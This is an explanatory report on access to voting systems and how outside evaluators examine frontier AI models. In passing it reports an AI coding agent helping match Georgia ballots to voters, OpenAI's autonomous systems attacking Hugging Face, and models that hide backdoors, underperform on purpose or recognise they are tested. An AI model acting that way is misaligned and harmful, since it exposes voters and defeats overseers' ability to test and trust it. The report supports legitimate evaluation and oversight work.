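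The commission did not dispute the flaw this time. Mark Radcliffe, its director of election innovation, said that only an expert with access to the machine that decrypted the votes could have faked a proof. He was confident that nobody had, according to iTnews' *NSW iVote system may have been vulnerable to voter fraud at election*, and said the commission was installing an improved proof that Scytl had supplied in October. Some had suggested that a digital signature from the mixing server would have exposed a fake. Teague answered that the commission ran both the mixing and the decryption on Scytl's software, so it was unreasonable to assume that nobody could corrupt both.

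Scytl responded differently than it had in February. It thanked Teague by name for the first disclosure under its review programme, which more than 60 people had joined, and said it had updated its documentation. The 45-day wait did little harm here because the election was long over. The harm came from the months before the wait, when people had cast about 234,000 votes through iVote and the public had only the commission's word about the second flaw. Teague said in the University of Melbourne's *Report exposes flaw in iVote system used in NSW election* that if the code had been open before the election, the errors "might have been accurately understood and mitigated in time".

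### The end of iVote

A parliamentary committee that examined access in 2020 recommended that the commission release iVote's source code six months before each election and limit non-disclosure agreements to what security required. The government agreed in April 2021 but did not say how the non-disclosure agreements would change. It also accepted in principle that a different company should supply the software voters used to check their votes. In 2019 Scytl had supplied both the voting and the checking software, so voters could check the company's first program only by using its second.

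The government rejected a further proposal for a panel of technical experts who could publicly recommend against using the system, saying the panel would undermine the electoral commissioner's independence. Teague called the accepted changes a "face-saving rearrangement of deckchairs" and pointed out that disclosing the code would remain a crime.

In December 2021, voters could not get into iVote on the day of the state's local council elections. The commission shelved the system in January 2022, iTnews reported. In March it ruled out using iVote at the 2023 state election because it had run out of time to deploy an updated version. A day later, iTnews reported that a court had ordered three councils to vote again because the missing votes could have changed the results.

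iVote therefore ended because it broke down in public. The flaws in its proofs had led to patches, a review programme and a promise of earlier access, but the commission had gone on using it. The withdrawal also had a cost. By early August 2022, advocates for blind voters had filed a human rights complaint, saying the decision denied these voters a secret ballot. The commission returned to the subject in the NSW Electoral Commission's *Technology assisted voting* (2023), an interim review. It wanted a law to prevent a technical failure from invalidating an election, and its final report said that a revival would need broader legislation, according to iTnews' *NSW internet voting revival needs even more legal changes*.

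### How much can one pair of cases show?

Switzerland and New South Wales make an unusually close comparison because the same vendor supplied both systems, the shuffle proofs were very similar, and both had the trapdoor in the same month. New South Wales repaired the trapdoor during its election because people with no connection to the state had read the Swiss code. A later review for the NSW Electoral Commission found that iVote's code had changed little since 2019 except in the mixing component, which Scytl had updated because of the problems in Switzerland.

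Besides relying on secrecy, New South Wales had hired a firm called Demtech to examine iVote's code before the election. Demtech judged the quality generally high, except for the mixer, which was unfinished and had apparently not been through quality assurance. It also raised a concern about the decryption proof, CIO reported. Demtech therefore had doubts about both components that later proved faulty, although it reviewed an earlier version of the code and did not report the attacks. The NSW Electoral Commission's *iVote Project Code Review Report* (2019) says that none of the issues was serious enough to rule out using the software. The commission published the report in late July, too late for voters to consider Demtech's doubts when choosing how to vote.

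The two authorities' different responses are weaker evidence for publication. Version 2.1 of sVote had not yet been used in a real election, so Swiss Post could hold it back with modest disruption. The New South Wales commission would have had to interrupt an election in which many thousands of people had already voted. It might have patched the flaw and continued even if its code had been public for years.

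Switzerland's rule also came too late for some elections. Cantons had been using version 1.0 since 2016, but nobody reported the fault in its return codes until outsiders studied the newer version in 2019. The people who made the best-known discovery avoided Swiss Post's contract by using a copy of the code from outside its official channel. The ordinance probably made such copies easier to find, as the researchers suggested, but a stricter operator might have kept the code from spreading.

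Published code can also go unread. Haines and colleagues checked other freely downloadable mixing software and found the same weakness in several places, including two versions of the research project Stadium and an extension to a Swiss university's voting library. These were mostly prototypes, and a system about to handle a country's votes attracts more attention. Even there, a handful of specialists did the checking. Teague, for example, took part in the 2015 iVote study, the Swiss findings and the November 2019 report.

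The comparison covers only the flaws that someone found. Lewis, Pereira and Teague had looked at only a small fraction of the Swiss code. By the end of 2019 they had published three ways to forge proofs in sVote, while the public knew of two such flaws in iVote. Outsiders had been able to examine sVote earlier and more freely, so the higher count does not show that it was the worse system. Scytl said it had also sold internet voting systems in Canada, Brazil, Mexico, India and the United Kingdom. Haines and colleagues could not say whether any of those had the same flaws, because many of Scytl's other customers did not publish their code.

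## Has access to voting systems been abused?

Yes. After the 2020 election, people who believed it had been stolen copied voting software in Georgia and Colorado with the permission of local officials, and copies spread online. In 2025, federal officials pursuing the same claim obtained voting machines from Puerto Rico, and they have not published what their contractor found. Nobody is known to have used published research to change votes, though a published flaw exposed how some Georgians had probably voted.

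### The case for restriction

Security fixes reach voting machines much more slowly than they reach phones, which a manufacturer can update overnight. A voting vendor usually needs to get a fix certified first, and then county staff have to install it on each machine well before the next election. After receiving Halderman's report, Dominion took about 15 months to get an update certified. If the court had published the full report at once, attackers could have studied it throughout the 2022 midterm elections, when no certified fix existed.

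The privacy flaw in Dominion's scanners became public before a certified fix was available. The scanners give each ballot record a number that looks random, but the numbers follow a predictable sequence, so anyone who knows the method can recover the order in which people voted. Researchers published the flaw in October 2022, a month before the midterms and five months before the update was certified.

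Springer (2026), in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, described how little skill it took to use this flaw to match Georgia ballots to voters. Springer, a mathematician with no background in security, paid $20 for an AI coding agent and gave it the 2022 paper and two sets of public records. The agent never refused or raised concerns, and within hours it had recovered the order in which 1.52 million ballots were cast. The public records alone were enough to match about 1 per cent of early in-person voters to a single ballot, because nobody else of their party and ballot type had voted in their precinct that day. The fuller matches at two voting sites also relied on scanner logs and check-in records.

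A commenter on Springer's post objected that people do not always scan their ballots in the order they sign in, and that nobody can verify a match without exposing someone's vote. This is a good reason to doubt some of the matches at the two sites, but it matters much less for the 1 per cent, whose matches did not depend on sign-in order.

Officials also worry about how the public will interpret true findings. While Halderman's report was under seal, the Georgia Secretary of State's office complained that it was generating misleading articles and was "not an objective, academic study by a non-biased actor". False claims have also harmed vendors. Fox News agreed in 2023 to pay Dominion $787.5 million over allegations that Dominion's machines had rigged the 2020 election.

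### Coffee County, Georgia

On 7 January 2021, Misty Hampton, the election supervisor of Coffee County, Georgia, let a forensics team working for Trump's allies into the county election office. Niesse's *Pro-Trump team copied Georgia election data, records show* describes subpoenaed documents confirming that the team copied data from an election server, voter check-in computers and ballot memory cards. The team shared the software and data with people inside and outside Georgia, partly over the internet.

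The plaintiffs in *Curling*, not the state, discovered the breach later in 2021, while suing Georgia over the security of the same equipment.

*What the Heck Happened in Coffee County, Georgia?* (Bower, 2023) reports that the copying featured prominently in the Fulton County district attorney's August 2023 indictment of Trump and 18 others. Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had tried to overturn the 2020 result, and Scott Hall, a bail bondsman, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that autumn and received probation. Hampton pleaded not guilty. The courts later removed the district attorney from the case, and in November 2025 her replacement dropped the charges against the remaining defendants.

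### Mesa County, Colorado

Tina Peters, the elected clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, gave an outsider another man's security badge in May 2021. The outsider used it to attend a confidential software update and copied the hard drive of the county's election server. That August, passwords for the equipment appeared online, and copies of the drive circulated at a conference for people who believed the 2020 election had been stolen. The state barred the county from using the machines again.

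Some of those people analysed the copies and announced that they had found proof of manipulation. The county's Republican district attorney investigated in 2022 and traced the supposed proof to ordinary actions by election staff.

A jury convicted Peters in 2024, and a judge sentenced her to nine years. Governor Jared Polis commuted the sentence in May 2026. Peters is now on parole, and nothing in its terms prevents her from working in elections (Slevin, 2026). A California county official has announced plans to hire her. *Top GOP election official emailed with anti-voting activists*, a newsletter from the advocacy outlet Democracy Docket, says Colorado's highest court "shut the door" on Peters in September.

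In both counties, an insider let the outsiders in. These cases are a strong argument for guarding election offices and supervising the people who run them, but a weaker one against research, because neither breach depended on anything a researcher had published.

### Real flaws and false claims

Powell's November 2020 lawsuit to overturn Georgia's result used evidence from *Curling* about weaknesses in the state's machines. The researchers had already rejected that use of their work. Less than two weeks after the election, 59 specialists, including Halderman, Appel and Blaze, wrote that they knew of no credible evidence that anyone had altered the outcome in any state by technical means.

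Michigan also asked Halderman to examine the evidence for one of the best-known allegations. Antrim County, a Republican area of the state, had at first reported a win for Joe Biden. A report written for a lawsuit claimed that Dominion had designed its system to produce errors. Halderman found that county staff had changed the ballot design late and had not updated all the scanners.

Such replies have not ended the misuse. Landay, Banco and Stewart of Reuters report that Kurt Olsen, a lawyer whom Trump enlisted to reinvestigate the 2020 election, pursued a theory that Dominion machines contained malicious code controlled by Venezuela. Part of the theory is that the code came from Smartmatic, another voting company. Halderman told Reuters that this claim was "technically incoherent" because the two companies' products use different platforms and programming languages.

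Secrecy probably would not have helped. Georgia's secretary of state blamed misleading coverage on a report that the public could not read, so he called on Halderman to ask the judge to release it.

### Federal examinations in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, obtained Dominion voting machines that Puerto Rico had used in its 2024 election. It hired Mojave Research, a small cybersecurity firm, to copy a system without the vendor's oversight, according to Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* (2026).

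Mojave found at least 12 serious vulnerabilities in commercial software on the system, all of them already known and with fixes available, and exploited five. The firm also found passwords that were easy to crack, disabled firewalls and active cellular modems. It found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the weaknesses or altered votes, but wanted another six months to a year to examine the data.

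ODNI's authority for this work is disputed. In a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post, it cited its "broad statutory authority" to analyse intelligence related to election security. Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, told Congress that the US attorney in Puerto Rico had requested the operation. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the administration, argued in *To Protect Elections, Congress Must Rein in Intelligence Agency* (2026) that ODNI had neither the legal authority nor the expertise, and had shown no evidence of foreign involvement that would justify its role. The Center added that even the EAC and CISA have no power to seize voting systems.

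Landay and colleagues reported that Olsen repeatedly told Mojave it was "clearly doing it wrong" when it did not find the code he expected. He also accused the firm of secretly taking money from the billionaire George Soros, which Mojave and Soros's foundation denied. ODNI ordered Mojave to stop work in October 2025 and says the firm had finished its analysis. Mojave's chief executive, Jason Wareham, believes the firm lost the work partly because it had not found what some officials wanted.

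Mojave submitted its report in July 2025, but the government had still not published it in August 2026, according to Lyngaas's *When they didn’t find fraud while testing a voting machine*. Mojave's executives therefore described their findings at DEF CON. Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion in 2025, said it had never received the report. Mojave had also proposed an emergency plan to make states update their software, but two sources told Banco (2026) that nobody had carried it out. The White House separately held back ODNI's own study of voting machines, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *White House delaying release of voting machine security study* (2026).

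Other federal efforts went beyond examining machines already in hand:

- **Fulton County, Georgia:** The FBI seized ballots from the 2020 election on 28 January 2026. It had a search warrant, so its formal authority was clearer than ODNI's in Puerto Rico, but the case began with a referral that Olsen had drafted. In July a federal judge refused the Justice Department's demand for election workers' personal details, noting that the deadline for prosecuting any crimes from 2020 had long passed, Capitol Beat (2026) reported.
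- **CISA:** Political appointees asked the agency in 2025 to acquire a voting machine secretly, hack it and report back so that the White House could have the findings. The agency did not do so, according to Mannix and Clark (2026), in *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency*.
- **Colorado:** A lobbyist who said he was working for Stephen Miller, Trump's homeland security adviser, asked ten county clerks for access to Dominion machines, Common Dreams reported.

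Official access is therefore not always trustworthy. A warrant or government contract can authorize examiners to open a machine, but it does not ensure that anyone will publish or act on what they find. Mojave's technical work seems to have been honest, and its chief technology officer, Manbir Gulati, said the ODNI staff who supervised it never pressed for false or slanted findings. But other officials could end the work and keep the report from the public and the vendor. By contrast, in California in 2007, Debra Bowen published her reviewers' reports even though they reflected badly on the state's certification.

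### Has anyone used published research to change votes?

There is no known case of abuse. Halderman, CISA and Mojave saw no sign that anyone had used the flaws in Dominion equipment in an election. Senator Warner's office (2026) wrote that the intelligence agencies, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security agree that nobody changed votes in 2020. Documents that Trump declassified in July 2026 did not contradict this. They included a January 2020 assessment that an attack on electronic counting could delay results but would probably not affect certified results, according to The Pulse of NH's *Declassified documents touted by Trump*.

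This absence of evidence means little if an attack would have gone unnoticed. That might have happened on the paperless machines of the 2000s, because code like the Princeton team's could erase the traces of its tampering. Paper ballots make the evidence much stronger. Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand in November 2020 and confirmed the result, which nearly rules out a software attack large enough to have decided that contest. The hand count provides little evidence about smaller contests on the same ballots, because nobody recounted those.

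Researchers have been publishing flaws in voting machines since 2003, and opponents of publication cannot point to one altered election. That record doesn't prove publication is safe, since attackers may not have tried yet. The best-documented harm is the loss of ballot secrecy that Springer demonstrated. Publication contributed to it, but so did Georgia's failure to install the fix. Officials there had known of the flaw since 2022, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

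### What AI changes about secrecy

Springer argued that voters were once protected because a trained programmer needed weeks or months to turn a research paper into a working attack, and that AI agents have removed much of this protection. A published flaw is now more dangerous until it is fixed.

Keeping software secret also protects less than it used to. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (April 2026) warned that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could let amateurs find flaws that once took a government's resources to find. It called this a difference "only in degree", because officials already plan for skilled attackers and nearly every vote now has a paper record, up from three quarters in 2016.

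The paper record protects the count, but it would not have stopped Springer, who needed only public data. Dominion's software is also no longer much of a secret. Anyone who kept a copy from Coffee or Mesa County can ask a model to search it for flaws, while researchers who respect the law have to wait for permission. The sensible response is to fix known flaws much faster, because secrecy now gives officials less time to do so.

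### Telling research from abuse

Good intentions are a poor test of abuse, because Peters also said she was protecting elections. A better test is whether the examiners obtained the equipment lawfully, avoided real election data that they might expose or damage, told the people who could fix the problem, and explained their methods well enough for others to check the results.

| | Lawful custody | Real election data | Notice | Checkable methods |
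|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halderman and Springall | Yes, by court order | Not used | State at once, Dominion after five months | Yes, from 2023 |
| Coffee County | No | Copied | None | No |
| Mesa County | No | Copied | None | Copies online, but the main claim failed |
| Mojave | Disputed | Copied | To ODNI; Liberty says it has no report | Talk given, report unpublished |
| Springer | Yes, public records | Used | State had known of the flaw since 2022 | Described, but matches are hard to verify |

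No single criterion determines whether access was abused. Hari Prasad may have studied a stolen machine in India, but he and his colleagues published what they found. Springer put voters' privacy at risk by using real ballot records, but a test on invented records would not have shown that Georgians were exposed. The access in Coffee County fails every criterion, and a rule could have barred it without barring any of the researchers who worked with permission, under a court order or on machines they had bought.

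## How much can outside evaluators of frontier models see?

Researchers can buy a used voting machine and open it, but they can see only what the developer chooses to show them of a closed AI model. Since October 2026, six people from the evaluator METR have worked inside Anthropic with almost the same tools as its own risk team. OpenAI has agreed to admit staff from four organisations on narrower terms. Other evaluators have often had only a model's written answers and about a week to study them. European rules push developers to offer more access, while American laws and pledges leave the details largely to the companies.

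### From a public account to the model's internals

An evaluator with an ordinary account tests the finished product. This can be enough to show that the product does something harmful, but it is a poor guide to what the underlying model could do. Charnock and colleagues point out that this is because safeguards can hide a model's abilities and usage limits can keep an evaluator from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics. The evaluator also can't start testing until the public is already using the product.

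Black-box access before release can include much more than customers get. The developer may supply checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and a "helpful-only" version that answers even harmful requests. It may also switch off the filters and reveal the reasoning traces. Finding a dangerous ability this way shows that it exists, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Black-box tests have been especially unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off.

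With grey-box access, evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data. Fine-tuning can draw out abilities that ordinary questions miss, giving a better idea of the most a model could do. Developers have reason to be wary, because an outsider can use the model's probabilities to work out details of its design.

White-box access lets an evaluator search the model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming on a test. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model by January 2026. White-box access also carries the greatest risk that someone will reconstruct parts of the model, but evaluators can work on site or through an interface so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

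Even complete access to a model does not reveal what the company's own tests found or how the company supervises the model in use. The paper therefore proposes three levels that combine access to the model with company information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, reasoning traces and a helpful-only version | Outline of training topics, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; finds obvious flaws |
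| AL2 | Fine-tuning, probabilities, filter responses | Detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of what the model can do |
| AL3 | Internal activity, custom training methods, the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | The best estimates, plus checks on the company's own results |

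Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. But some evaluators have been given less time than AL1 calls for. They had about a week with each of two Anthropic models released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

### How thin access produces a false negative

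A false negative is a test result that misses a real danger. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 10,000 times it is asked a certain question. An evaluator with black-box access asks the question 1,000 times. The chance that all 1,000 answers are harmless is about 90 per cent (0.9999 to the power of 1,000), so the evaluator will probably see nothing wrong. After release, the public asks the question a million times, and the model gives the instructions about 100 times.

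After 1,000 harmless answers, the evaluator could have more cautiously reported only that, with 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of harmful answers was below about 3 in 1,000. The evaluator would still not have found the problem.

Grey-box access might have helped, because it reveals the model's probabilities. The evaluator can write the start of a dangerous answer, read off the probability of each piece in turn and multiply them. The product is the chance that the model will begin its answer with exactly those words, and the evaluator can calculate it without waiting for the model to produce them. This is why Charnock and colleagues say that access to probabilities gives more accurate estimates than sampling. The method still depends on the evaluator thinking of the right question and opening words.

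### From testing models to examining companies

In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since then and that other evaluators also had little access before release.

By late 2025 such tests were more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described giving outside testers early checkpoints, some of the company's own test results and, in some cases, reasoning traces or models with fewer safeguards. The testers signed non-disclosure agreements.

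OpenAI also asked outsiders to review work they could not easily repeat. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model, it fine-tuned a copy to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers had the computers and expertise to run that experiment, so the reviewers examined OpenAI's methods and results. Their advice changed the final experiment. A review like this can catch a bad method, but the reviewers depend on the developer's account of what happened.

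Evaluators meanwhile began to study the companies as well as the models. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In May 2026 it published a risk report covering several developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites that report for the point that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company's monitoring may not cover every place where its staff use the model.

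The push for much deeper access followed an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the details shook the AI field. Apollo argued that the usual test of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Such a test also misses risks from models that a company uses internally before release, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, because an evaluator who arrives just before release cannot prevent what has already happened.

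In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same kind of access.

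### METR inside Anthropic

METR's six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team, a Japanese news site reported in 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove some sensitive information from what they publish.

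The value of company records is clearest in METR's work on automated research, meaning the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Testing a model can show whether it can do research tasks, but not how much it has sped up work at a particular company, which depends on how the staff use it. METR took up this question in its November review of Anthropic's risk report. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already. The disagreement is modest, but an outsider with only Anthropic's public report would have had much less basis for it.

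Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people misuse biology, and with the consulting firm Accenture. In October Anthropic said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

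### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has a defined subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Access and duration |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and records |
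| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Analysis of model internals with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Checkpoints and records from that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with reasoning traces |

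Some of this goes well beyond ordinary testing before release. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and internal use. Goodfire studies models' internals, which few outsiders have been able to do with a closed model. But OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

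Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how much control OpenAI keeps over Transluce's access. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, transcripts from earlier training and tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. If it refuses, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

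Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

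These restrictions matter because an assessor may not know what to ask for. Employees can point out a problem that isn't in the selected records, and their messages can show how they reacted to a warning at the time. In 2007, California's reviewers received some documents late, but they could look for any weakness in a voting system.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company for formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

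The point about standards is only partly right. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, although they do not bind any developer. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible. He welcomed the work and the choice of assessors, but noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise.

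The dispute was continuing in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine definitively whether models could act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it. If so, a report that finds no problem could mean either that the models behaved well or that the evidence of bad behaviour was in records Apollo never saw.

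### Other developers and the rules they face

Less is public about evaluators' access at other companies. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues cite Google for including outside tests in its pre-release risk assessments and Amazon for giving evaluators black-box access before release, but neither practice amounts to embedding evaluators.

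The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

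The Code requires that evaluators get "appropriate" access, information and time. It sets 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations but does not define the right depth of access. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap by matching their three access levels to three standards that the Code mentions: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. On their reading, AL1 is the minimum a signatory must provide, though they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement. The Code is more specific about outsiders who monitor a model after its release. They must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning traces.

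The AI Act also provides for ordered access. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it through an interface or to its source code. This power is the closest to the one Debra Bowen used in California, because the developer does not choose the examiners.

California's current AI law, SB 53, requires much less. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

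The voluntary White House Accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before those standards exist. Hiring an auditor is also a much looser commitment than granting employee-like access, because an auditor might see only the documents that a company prepares.

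### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Developers generally choose their evaluators, except when the European Commission evaluates a model itself. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and must approve each member of Transluce's staff. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its assessors, some of whom declined, and that payment never depended on the results. American voting vendors also choose and pay their testers, but they must pick a laboratory accredited by a federal commission, which also decides whether to certify the system.

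Donations fund METR, although developers have given it free use of their models. Gyges (2026) still argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small for the job and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

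METR disagreed with Anthropic in November, which is some evidence of independence, but they disagreed about an early warning, not about whether the models were dangerous. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Funding METR through donations does not solve this problem, because METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Amodei offered bank supervisors as the precedent, but they have legal powers that a bank cannot cancel.

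## Who decides what AI evaluators may publish?

Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI write their own conclusions, but the companies can stop them from publishing much of the supporting evidence. In November 2026 METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic has since refused to show the full text to a British parliamentary committee. When voting researchers and vendors disagreed about publication in New Jersey and Georgia, a judge decided, but the AI evaluators have no judge to turn to.

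### What Anthropic can remove

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before any METR staff began working inside the company. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and METR's review (2026) covered the redactions in the public version.

The next review showed that a clause about redactions does not stop a company from putting less into a report so that it needs no redactions. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in its February risk report, but the section on automated research relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material.

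When METR began working inside Anthropic in August, the company had the right to redact "any non-public information" from what METR published. This right was very wide because the arrangement was meant to show METR things the public could not see. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether any finding depended significantly on it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic therefore could not change METR's conclusions, but it could remove the information readers needed to check them.

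### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

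Most of the team estimated that, on tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence readers can see is a score called the AECI. It combines results from many benchmarks and is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR calculated that since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reported that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

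An acceleration of 1.1 would hardly be worth reporting, but 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate in a single year. The published scores are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth, so METR's answer depends partly on evidence that Anthropic removed. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is almost as wide as the range from the scores. The two ranges measure different things, however, and comparing them does not show how much the removed evidence added.

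The redactions matter more for predicting what happens next. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations.

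METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to protect.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Brinsa reported that METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

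METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what it meant. Readers lost more by not seeing the material because other experts could reasonably have interpreted it differently. A trusted evaluator's summary might have been nearly as good as the original if the evidence had clearly pointed one way.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about this kind of reliance six weeks earlier, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because accountants agree on the rules. AI evaluators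 are still working out theirs, and they can hardly do so if each sees different secret evidence.

### A private estimate and a public one

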